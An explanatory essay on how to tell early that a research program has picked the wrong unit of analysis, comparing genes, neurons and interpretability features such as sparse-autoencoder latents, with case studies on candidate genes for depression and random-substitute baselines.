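# Recognizing Early That a Research Program Has Chosen the Wrong Unit of Analysis

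## What a unit of analysis is and how it can be wrong

The unit of analysis is the kind of thing that researchers describe, count and intervene on to explain a system. For geneticists it has been the gene, and for many neuroscientists the neuron. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute, it is mostly the feature, a property that a network represents in its internal numbers. Researchers have to choose a unit early, usually before they have much evidence for it, and the choice affects which instruments they build and what they accept as a finding. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that if interpretability researchers make incorrect assumptions about a network's basic units, their analyses "will be doomed".

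A unit of analysis is wrong if it does not explain what its users claim it explains, however well they measure it. A wrong unit can still support good science, and at least one did so for decades.

### The gene, the neuron and the feature

Wilhelm Johannsen proposed the word "gene" in 1909. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he wanted a term free of any hypothesis about where genes are or what they consist of. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group then made the gene a working unit by breeding mutant fruit flies and counting how often two traits that were usually inherited together appeared separately in the offspring. More frequent separation meant that the two genes were farther apart on the chromosome, so the group could use these counts to map genes. Morgan remarked in his Nobel address that, for this kind of work, it made no difference whether the gene was a hypothetical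 unit or a material particle.

*Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene* (Portin, 2002) describes the classical gene as the indivisible unit of four things at once: transmission from parent to offspring, recombination (the exchange of stretches between paired chromosomes), mutation and function.

The neuron doctrine made a similar double claim. As *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes it, single neurons are both the structural and the functional units of the nervous system. On this view, a neuron's function is its receptive field, the sensory feature that activates it. Researchers therefore record from a cell, search for the stimulus that drives it best, and use that stimulus to define the cell's function. This method worked very well in early visual cortex but less well in motor cortex, where the correlation between a cell's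 activity and the movement was unstable.

The trouble with features starts with their definition. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, calls the feature the fundamental unit of neural network representations. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects that go by that name, including single neurons, directions in a vector space and the nodes of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Two teams that both report features can therefore be counting different things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) makes the related complaint that researchers often discuss mechanisms without defining the basic causal units underneath them.

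### Ways for a unit to be wrong

Whether a unit of analysis is right depends on its purpose. Philosophers of science usually define a mechanism as a set of parts whose organized activities are responsible for a phenomenon. On that definition, the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains. One common test for a good part is near-decomposability, which means that the things inside the part interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside it. Even so, Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that where one mechanism ends and the next begins always depends partly on convention. There is probably no single correct list of parts, then, but a list can still be wrong in many ways.

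**A unit can be too coarse**, as the classical gene was for two of its four jobs. Seymour Benzer infected a strain of bacteria with two mutants of a virus at once, neither of which could produce a plaque (a visible clearing in the bacteria) on that strain. If a plaque appeared anyway, the two mutants had recombined into a normal virus. Because he could screen huge numbers of viruses this way, he could detect very rare recombinations and so separate mutations that lay extremely close together. His *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955) described a region that had a single function but could be finely subdivided by mutation and recombination. The obituary *Seymour Benzer 1921–2007 The Man Who Took Us from Genes to Behaviour* reports that he eventually mapped about 20,000 mutants and resolved one gene into roughly 1,000 recombination units, each the size of a single nucleotide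 (one letter of the DNA). The unit of function was therefore about a thousand times bigger than the unit of recombination. Benzer decided that "gene" was a "dirty word" and proposed three replacements: the cistron for function, the recon for recombination and the muton for mutation.

**A unit can also be too fine.** *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, describes an extreme case. Suppose someone describes a network's internal states with a dictionary of patterns, and keeps enlarging the dictionary to make the description more accurate. In the limit, every recorded state has its own entry. The description is then perfectly accurate but explains nothing, because no entry applies to more than one state. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a unit is the right one.

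**A unit can be roughly the right size and still have the wrong boundaries.** The standard example is the polysemantic neuron, an artificial neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have the language model GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's behavior for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. This does not show that the other 98 percent are polysemantic, because GPT-4 may have explained them poorly. If a neuron contains parts of two different mechanisms, grouping whole neurons into larger blocks will not separate those parts, so the boundaries have to be redrawn.

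**Sometimes the right unit is the joint state of many items, because no single item explains anything on its own.** Imagine two cells that each fire on half of all trials, whatever the animal sees. When it sees a face, the cells either both fire or both stay silent; when it sees a house, exactly one fires. Together the cells identify the picture every time, though neither carries any information about it alone. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a messier example of this kind from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read task variables from the population's activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. *Linking neural population formatting to function* simulates neurons that all have the same tuning for the direction of a moving stimulus but differ at random in how strongly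 an expected reward changes their response. Populations built this way can represent motion and reward in separate dimensions or in the same ones, and a complete table of each neuron's tuning to motion would not show which.

Recording from single neurons is still useful. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review favorable to population methods, calls single-unit analyses indispensable for measuring selectivity, response latency and the variety among cells.

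### Faults that resemble a wrong unit

Early in a program, a wrong unit produces weak effects, results that other laboratories cannot repeat, and unexplained exceptions. A right unit can look much the same if researchers measure it badly. Hu and colleagues describe a case from the zebra finch. When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in the bird's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers after a while. The usual explanation is that the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. Two laboratories, each using one of these methods, could have reached opposite conclusions about the region, and neither could have learned from its result whether a brain region was the right unit to study. Interpretability research has the same difficulty. In activation patching, researchers overwrite part of a network's internal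 state with values from another run and measure how the output changes. Hu and colleagues note that the result can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and how they score the effect.

A good unit also gives confusing results if the question does not suit it. Morgan's school knew that many genes help produce a fruit fly's eye color and that one gene can affect several traits. They therefore asked only what changes in the fly when a particular gene changes, and they could answer that precisely. Anyone who had used the same data to look for the gene that makes the eye red would have found many exceptions, and might have concluded that the gene was the wrong unit. Johannsen had already warned in 1911 against talk of genes "for" a particular character, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of the concept.

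The three faults can be told apart by what fixes them. Better instruments or more data should fix bad measurement, and a more careful statement of the phenomenon should fix a badly chosen question. If the unit is wrong, the exceptions remain even as the measurements get more precise. The history of neuroscience offers some support for this. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) draws the lesson that better tools for recording neurons and tracing their connections did not automatically bring a better understanding of the brain. Waiting to see which remedy works takes years, so earlier signs are useful.

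### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an *activation*, and it can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. An *artificial neuron* is a single coordinate of a hidden layer. A *direction* is any fixed mixture of coordinates, such as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. A neuron is the special case of a direction that uses only one coordinate, while most directions combine several.

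Most current work treats a feature as a direction. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Sharkey and colleagues split into two claims: a network combines concepts by adding their vectors, and the size of a vector gives the intensity of the concept. They think the evidence supports a weak version, in which this holds for some concepts. The strong version, in which it holds for all concepts, is false for some models. As an alternative to directions, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that some of the units that drive a model's behavior are products of two vectors, one for an item and one for the item's role.

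If features are directions, a network might store more of them than it has neurons. This is the *superposition* hypothesis, which interpretability researchers usually credit to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. For example, two neurons give two dimensions, which three features could share as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½. Many networks set negative readings to zero, which removes this interference. But if the first two features are both on at strength 1, the reading for each is ½ instead of 1. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is off most of the time and two are rarely on together.

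Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since with more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose that two neurons store just two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). There is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features because the feature directions don't line up with the neurons. Superposition is therefore only one explanation of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

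### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

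A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts without a concept. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a *latent*, the SAE's candidate for a feature. The separate word matters, because whether a given latent corresponds to anything the network itself represents is exactly what is in dispute. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form. In slightly simpler notation, for an activation **x**:

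Encoder: **f** = σ(E**x** + **b**)

Decoder: **x̂** = D**f** + **c**

Loss: ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ · S(**f**)

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E, adds an offset **b** and applies a function σ that, in the simplest version, sets negative results to zero. The result, **f**, has one number per latent, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of D, by that latent's number in **f**, then adds the results together with another offset **c** to produce a copy of the activation. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, that increases when **f** has more nonzero entries or larger ones. S is often the sum of the entries of **f**. Some versions add a term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing.

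Suppose a layer has three neurons, which for simplicity stand for "blue", "square" and "striped". The input is a strongly blue, strongly square, faintly striped shape, with activation (3, 4, 0.5). The dictionary has one latent along each axis and a fourth, "blue square", along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The offset **c** is zero. Here are three ways to encode the shape.

| Latents in use | Squared error | Sum of entries | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
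|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue 3, square 4, striped 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| blue square 5, striped 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| blue square 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

An encoder can easily produce the value 5 for "blue square" with weights (5/3, 5/4, 0) and an offset of −5. Blue at strength 3 and square at strength 4 together give 5 + 5 + 0 − 5 = 5, while either alone gives 0.

With the heavy penalty, the third code has the lowest loss and the description omits the stripes, while with the light penalty, the second code has the lowest loss and the description includes them. The list of units therefore depends on a number the researcher picks. The code with separate entries for blue and square never has the lowest loss, even though those are the properties the network represents in this example. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with three colors and three shapes. Six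 latents would cover them, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for every combination, because then only one latent is active for each input instead of two.

Nobody knows the right answer in a real network, as they do in a toy example, so a disappointing result is hard to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues consider why an SAE might have no latent for a concept that a researcher is looking for. The network may not represent the concept the way people do, in which case the SAE is working as intended. The dictionary may also be too small, or the training text too narrow. They cite work in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text had no good latents for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on text in chat format did. Someone who had seen only the first set could have concluded that refusal is not a feature.

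A *circuit* is a set of connected units that researchers claim carries out one computation in the network. The units may be neurons, latents or attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). One well-known circuit is made of attention heads and identifies the indirect object of a sentence. A circuit describes how the parts work together, which a list of features does not, but whoever draws one has already chosen what its nodes are.

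### Useful units and canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs do not find such a set, and are unsure whether one exists. They also say that SAEs may remain useful, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task. Units can be useful without being canonical. Morgan's group made good maps using a gene that Benzer later showed was not atomic.

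Much of the later argument about features and circuits depends on which of these two claims someone is making. A team that calls its units useful has to show that they help with some task more than the available alternatives do. If it says they are the network's own units, it must also rule out other sets that would work equally well, and success on a task does not rule those out.

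## Writing down what the unit must do before testing it

The claim "Features are the basic units of neural networks" cannot fail a test without a definition of what a basic unit has to do. The first step in judging a unit is to replace claims like this with ones that some observation could contradict, before anyone has seen the results.

Some interpretability researchers were already asking for this when the unit was the single artificial neuron. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt wrote four versions, from very weak to strong, of one idea about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input.

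1. Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how a network works. Nothing counts against this, since nobody has said what a network without that foundation would look like.
2. If selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. This could fail, but it ignores how many such neurons would turn up by chance.
3. If a network needs selective neurons for its accuracy, removing them should lower its accuracy.
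4. Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions that combine several neurons, then zeroing the direction for curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The fourth version is the most useful because it includes a rival unit. Evidence against the neuron could support the direction, so researchers learn something either way.

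### Six demands on a unit

People who call something the right unit usually want one or more of six things from it. Three are the demands that Leask and colleagues make of a canonical set: it should be unique, complete and atomic. The other three concern what the units do:

- **Separable by intervention:** researchers can change one unit and affect only the behavior they attribute to it.
- **Stable across contexts:** the unit does the same job on new kinds of input.
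- **Useful for prediction:** someone who knows the state of the units can say what the system will do in cases nobody has checked yet.

A unit can meet some of these demands and fail others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could transform all of a language model's word embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words, with a matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights. The model would behave exactly as before with different coordinates, so both sets of coordinates are complete but neither is unique. In genetics, Morgan's gene was useful for prediction without being atomic, while a single nucleotide is about as atomic as a genetic unit can be but usually predicts very little on its own.

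A unit can also predict well on one dataset without being stable across others. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article *el*. On these data the neuron predicts the article perfectly, and "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. Only a new kind of input, such as a man with another job, could show which description is right.

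A unit that contributes to a system's behavior can still fail the demand for separability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) mentions networks whose behavior stays the same after researchers remove a component, because other pathways compensate. The title of *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors that language models make in mathematics, states the related result that locating something in a model does not guarantee that researchers can steer the model by intervening there.

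Success on one demand is therefore weak evidence for the others, though researchers often treat it as strong. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, calls this habit "validation metric substitution". For example, a team might support a claim about what causes a behavior by showing that its units are easy to interpret. Lee and colleagues think many proposed features fail three of the demands at once. Intervening on one feature changes several behaviors, the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs, and several features appear to control the same behavior.

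Not every program needs all six. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the demand for uniqueness. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the one true level, and Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. On this view, SAEs are not discredited when a larger dictionary splits one latent into several. A team that never asked for uniqueness can fairly give this reply, but a team that promised to find the network's true features and adopted this view only after seeing the splitting has changed its claim.

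### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers who use features have often not made clear which of these demands they are making. Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, tried to state the most ambitious version exactly in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), and divided it into two parts. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents all or nearly all of the features it uses as directions. The second, the monosemanticity assumption, is that each of these directions has a single meaning that a person could understand in isolation. If both are true, a large enough catalog of features would describe the network's whole computation. Some AI safety proposals rely on this, such as the plan to list every feature and check whether each one is safe.

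Smith accepts the weak version of the linear hypothesis and thinks SAEs can be useful even if nothing stronger is true. But finding more directions does little to support the strong version, since we would also expect to find many if only the weak version were true.

Smith's first argument against monosemanticity is that nobody can say what a simple concept is. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler. The second argument is that a direction could have a precise function inside the network and still correspond to nothing outside it. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network has directions like this, researchers who study only which texts activate them will probably not work out what they do.

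Smith uses an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett against the strong linear hypothesis. A system can follow a rule without storing it. A network might move chess knights legally because many small circuits and heuristics together produce legal moves, with no direction that represents the rule. Nor could a network explicitly store every rule it follows, because something has to apply each stored rule, and if that always required another stored rule, the process would never end. A complete list of the network's directions could therefore omit a rule the network follows.

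This argument is convincing, but it shows only that some computation must work without explicit representations, not how much of what matters in a language model works that way. A defender could also reply that features are the inputs and outputs of such computation. Smith has since become more confident, and wrote in a later review that the title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong.

Replies to the essay largely discussed what evidence could settle the matter. One reader thought that existing techniques could not distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. The same reader had helped test steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, and had found that many concepts did not steer well. The reader took this as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. Smith answered that stronger versions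 do seem to predict that a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge on one set of features, but knew of no evidence for this even in toy models.

In another thread, *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, Smith says the strong hypothesis is at least open to counterevidence, but its supporters often left it vague, and "disproving a vague hypothesis is quite difficult". Smith adds that people commonly rescue the hypothesis by adopting a vaguer definition of "feature".

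Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature": any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, and any property that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it, because they thought it important not to settle on a definition too early. That was reasonable for exploratory work, but the third definition is hard to test, because if no neuron responds to a property, the network may be too small. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), uses "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. On that definition a neuron, a direction and a curved surface can all be features, so no discovery about the shape of representations could count against features as the unit of analysis.

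More exact wording gives researchers something to test. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, separates the claim that a network stores features as directions from the claim that a linear function can read them back out, though people usually make the two together. Suppose a layer must store *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once. If any method of reading is allowed, the layer needs only a number of neurons proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*). If the reading must be linear, the paper proves that the layer needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) · log(*m*/*k*) neurons. When *m* is very large, doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the first number and nearly quadruples the second. Evidence that a network stores features as directions therefore does not by itself show that a linear function can read them out.

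### Three claims and their excuses

A claim about a unit should come with two lists, one of observations that would count against it and one of observations its supporters would excuse. The table gives both lists for three units. A candidate gene is a gene that researchers pick in advance, on biological grounds, as a likely cause of a trait.

| Unit | Claim | Would count against it | Holders would excuse |
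|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate gene | One variant of the chosen gene raises the risk of depression | The variant is no more common in depressed people than in others, in a sample large enough to detect the claimed effect | No difference in a small sample, or among people who have not been under stress |
| Single artificial neuron | A network needs its curve-selective neurons to recognize round objects | Accuracy on round objects stays the same after researchers remove all of these neurons | Accuracy stays the same after researchers remove one of them |
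| SAE latent | A large enough SAE has a latent for every concept the network uses | No SAE of any size tried has a latent for a common concept that the network clearly uses | The SAE has no latent for a rare concept |

An excuse is acceptable if it leads to a further prediction. If the gene matters only under stress, the effect should appear in a large sample of stressed people. If other neurons compensated for the missing one, removing many together should do more damage. Morcos and Leavitt describe a case in which the second excuse had some merit. When researchers removed neurons one at a time, the highly selective ones seemed no more important than the rest, but removing neurons cumulatively suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

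The excuse for SAEs is harder to test. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes an SAE that found 13 million features in the language model Claude. Some stood for neighborhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there. Olah inferred that there were at least a hundred times as many features still to find, and compared the rare ones to dark matter. This excuse covers only rare concepts, so the claim in the table could still fail if an SAE missed a common one. But Olah also thought that features below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to find, and the claim can't be tested for those. Smith objects that Olah's inference assumes a model needs a separate feature for each fact it can recall, which is part of what the strong hypothesis was supposed to establish.

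### Lowering the demand after the result

This step is wasted if researchers weaken the claim after seeing the result. The claim that every feature is a single direction is a useful test case because its supporters publicly revised it after problems arose.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week arranged in a circle. However they rotated the axes, the two coordinates shared at least about 0.95 bits of information, so the circle was a strong candidate for an irreducible feature. Their interventions on two larger models indicated that the models used such circles for tasks such as working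 out which day comes a certain number of days after another.

Anthropic's response, also by Olah, was that the earlier definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. Olah kept the second claim. Linearity now requires only that features add together and scale with intensity, so a feature can have several dimensions. Olah defended changing definitions as a normal part of research, citing Imre Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*. Engels and colleagues accept the distinction and agree that their circles are linear in the broader sense.

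The revision was open, and the new claim can still fail. Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board". But the claim that features are one-dimensional did fail, which matters for SAEs because each of their latents is a single direction. Engels and colleagues argue that an SAE will probably use many latents to represent a circular feature, in which case the number of latents is not the number of features.

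A dated record makes such changes easy to see. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that if researchers fix a numerical pass mark before the analysis, a failed claim cannot be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of methods for improving the prompts given to language models, lists 18 predictions that its researchers wrote down in advance. Five held, nine failed and four held in part, although the researchers already had long experience with the measurements. One important prediction would have passed if they had recalculated the threshold afterwards, but they counted it as a miss.

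Researchers can still learn from a result and revise their plans. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) kept every version of its plan. After the first test, it left the verdict unchanged and wrote new criteria only for experiments whose data did not yet exist. A plan can also specify when a prediction should not be scored. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) marks a prediction as unscoreable if the instrument or the intervention failed a validity check, and never changes that mark to a pass or a failure later.

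One objection is that the pass marks are arbitrary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) considers this objection for steering, where the line between working well and working badly may differ from case to case. But even an arbitrary mark is harder to adjust to fit the results if researchers choose it first. A more serious problem is that they can choose a mark that is too easy to meet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes two testable claims from Anthropic's work on SAEs, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. But a team that finds many interpretable latents has learned little until it knows how many the same method would find if the unit were wrong.

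## Comparing the unit with random substitutes

Researchers can find out how well a method does with a wrong unit by repeating the whole analysis on a random substitute. They choose a substitute that cannot have the property they claim for the unit, such as a randomly picked gene or an untrained network. If the substitute scores about as well as the unit, the unit's score is no evidence that the unit is right.

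The check is usually cheap because it reuses data and software that the program already has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple way to turn it into a significance test. Score the real unit, then score B random substitutes, and count the substitutes that do at least as well as the real one. The p-value, roughly the chance of a result this good if the unit is no better than random, is

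(1 + count) / (B + 1)

If 20 substitutes all score lower than the unit, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Candidate genes for depression

A *variant* is a version of a stretch of DNA that some people carry and others do not. A *polymorphism* is a place in the genome where at least two variants are common. At most polymorphisms, people differ by a single letter, but at some they differ in how many times a short sequence repeats. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene and check whether a variant of it is more common among people with the trait they are studying. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), they test millions of variants without choosing a gene in advance.

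Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37 percent of the variation in people's risk of depression, so it made sense to look for the variants responsible. In the 1990s researchers could afford to measure only a few variants, and the one they studied most was 5-HTTLPR, a repeating sequence in the gene for the serotonin transporter. This was a reasonable choice because the transporter carries serotonin back into nerve cells, many antidepressants block it, and a leading theory gave serotonin a central role in depression. The variant was also common, large enough to measure easily, and in a region that helps control how active the gene is.

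Early studies found associations, but replications gave mixed results. In 2003 the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people with the short version of 5-HTTLPR. This could explain the mixed results, because a study that ignored stress might miss the gene's effect. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by mid-2018, and many researchers turned to gene-by-environment interactions, in which a variant's effect depends on what a person has lived through. Others tried different polymorphisms in the same genes. Both groups still treated the candidate gene as the unit of analysis and explained the failed replications in other ways.

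In 2019 a team of geneticists tested all of these ideas on data from 621,214 people. They identified 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten published studies of depression. For 16 of the genes, researchers had concentrated on one polymorphism in each. The team preregistered its analyses and tested each of these polymorphisms against up to eight measures of depression, alone and in combination with childhood abuse, adult trauma, recent trauma and poverty.

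They set a lenient significance threshold, a p-value of about 0.003, which is 0.05 divided by 16. A GWAS usually requires 0.00000005 because it runs so many tests that false associations would otherwise far outnumber true ones, as *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association* explains. Some defenders of candidate genes had blamed this strict threshold when GWAS failed to find their genes, and using the lenient one ruled out that explanation.

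No interaction passed. One polymorphism passed on its own, in COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Each copy of one variant was associated with a current symptom score about 1.7 percent lower, and a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably. With 16 polymorphisms and eight measures, we would expect about 0.4 passes by chance, so a single pass is unremarkable. When the team combined the variants within each gene, only DRD2, a dopamine receptor gene, passed. It passed by a wide margin in one large dataset but not in the other, and the team could not explain the difference.

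As a set, the 18 candidate genes were no more strongly associated with any measure of depression than other genes were. The researchers of the 1990s would have done about as well by choosing genes at random.

Defenders had also argued that very large studies measure depression badly, often with a short questionnaire. To simulate this problem, the team assumed effects that a study of 1,000 people would have an even chance of detecting, and then decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma by coin toss. A sample like theirs would still have detected the effects almost every time.

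The real data supported the same conclusion, because the same questionnaires did detect other causes. People who had suffered childhood trauma had 1.655 times the odds of a depression diagnosis. The odds ratio for the interaction between childhood trauma and 5-HTTLPR was 0.988, where 1 means no interaction. The team also tested the 16 strongest results from a GWAS in a separate sample. Three passed, and the team had expected two to seven to pass with effects so small.

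### What a sample of 345 could show

Some of the problem was visible well before 2019. A review of 103 gene-by-environment studies from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. Ninety-six percent of the new findings were statistically significant, but only 27 percent of the replication attempts were. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones, the opposite of what real effects would be expected to produce.

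*Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?*, a review of 315 papers covering 34 candidate genes, comes close to an accidental test with substitutes. Between 67 and 83 percent of the studies reported a significant interaction, and the rate did not seem to depend on which gene they had studied. If some of the genes mattered and others did not, we would expect the rate to vary. The evidence is only suggestive, since about 70 percent of the studies used samples that also appeared in other reports. The reviewers thought the high rate was consistent with a theory about people's susceptibility to their social environment, but allowed that publication bias might be involved.

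A rough calculation shows how little a study of 345 people could have found. The *power* of a study is its chance of a significant result when the effect is real. In a GWAS of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest evidence had an odds ratio of 1.044, which means that each copy raised the odds of depression by 4.4 percent. To detect it with 80 percent power, a study needs about 34,100 people, half of them with depression. In a study of that size, the estimated effect is on average 2.80 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to be significant at all, plus 0.84 to be significant 80 percent of the time. This distance grows with the square root of the sample size, so for 345 people it is

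2.80 × √(345 / 34,100) ≈ 0.28

An estimate that averages 0.28 will exceed 1.96 about 4.7 percent of the time and fall below −1.96 about 1.2 percent of the time. The power is therefore about 6 percent. A variant with no effect would give a significant result 5 percent of the time.

On these numbers, about one significant result in five would have the wrong sign. The rest would exaggerate the effect by a factor of about seven or more, because smaller estimates would not be significant. In a sample of 345, a significant result needs an odds ratio of at least 1.35, which helps to explain why small studies kept reporting large effects.

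The calculation is only an illustration, because 345 comes from studies of interactions, while 34,100 is for the effect of a variant on its own. But interactions usually require far larger samples, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 systematic review, so the real studies were probably no better off than the calculation suggests.

Sullivan (2007), in *Spurious Genetic Associations*, simulated realistic data for ten single-letter polymorphisms in the COMT gene to see how easily a typical study would produce false positives. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance is lower within a single gene because people tend to inherit neighboring variants together, but it rises again if researchers test several outcomes or subgroups.

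Studies of other disorders found similar results. *No Significant Association of 14 Candidate Genes With Schizophrenia* compared 1,870 people who had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder with 2,002 who had neither. The 14 genes included COMT and DRD2.

### The gene or the statistics

The literature filled up with positive results because samples were too small, journals preferred such results, and researchers had many ways to analyze the same data. Geneticists had largely fixed these faults by 2019, but the candidate genes did no better in samples hundreds of times larger, so poor statistics do not explain why almost nothing was left when the statistics improved.

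The failed claim was that a researcher could pick one gene on biological grounds and find an effect in it large enough to study by itself. That is narrower than the claim that genes matter for depression. GWAS researchers also study variants, many of them in or near genes, and their findings replicate about as often as they should. Depression seems to involve a great many variants with tiny effects, and researchers have kept finding more.

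A gene becomes a candidate on biological grounds, and for depression, choosing genes on those grounds worked no better than chance. The gene could still be a good unit if researchers picked the wrong ones, and DRD2 may even turn out to be a right one. But anyone who makes this argument has to give up the candidate gene as a unit.

*Interactions of the CSF3R polymorphism and early stress on future orientation* describes how psychologists have since moved toward genome-wide screening. The shift is incomplete. *Candidate gene-environment interactions in substance abuse* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2023), published four years after the large test, still summarizes 44 studies of the older kind.

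### The dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to track the task. A scan contains thousands of small volumes, and some will appear to match any pattern by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

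*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that the same correction will not always solve it. In one of its main experiments, the researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For comparison, they trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

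An untrained network gives each word its own vector, which is meaningless but the same every time. A probe can therefore learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Guessing is the wrong comparison because it attributes to the network information that was already in the words.

Trained layers sometimes still beat their random substitutes. BERT's middle layers did when the researchers probed for parts of speech. The researchers also tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The model's word vectors explained about 45 percent of the variation in location on their own, and about 38 percent after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was large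 compared with the noise. The network had therefore learned something about geography that was not in its word vectors, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

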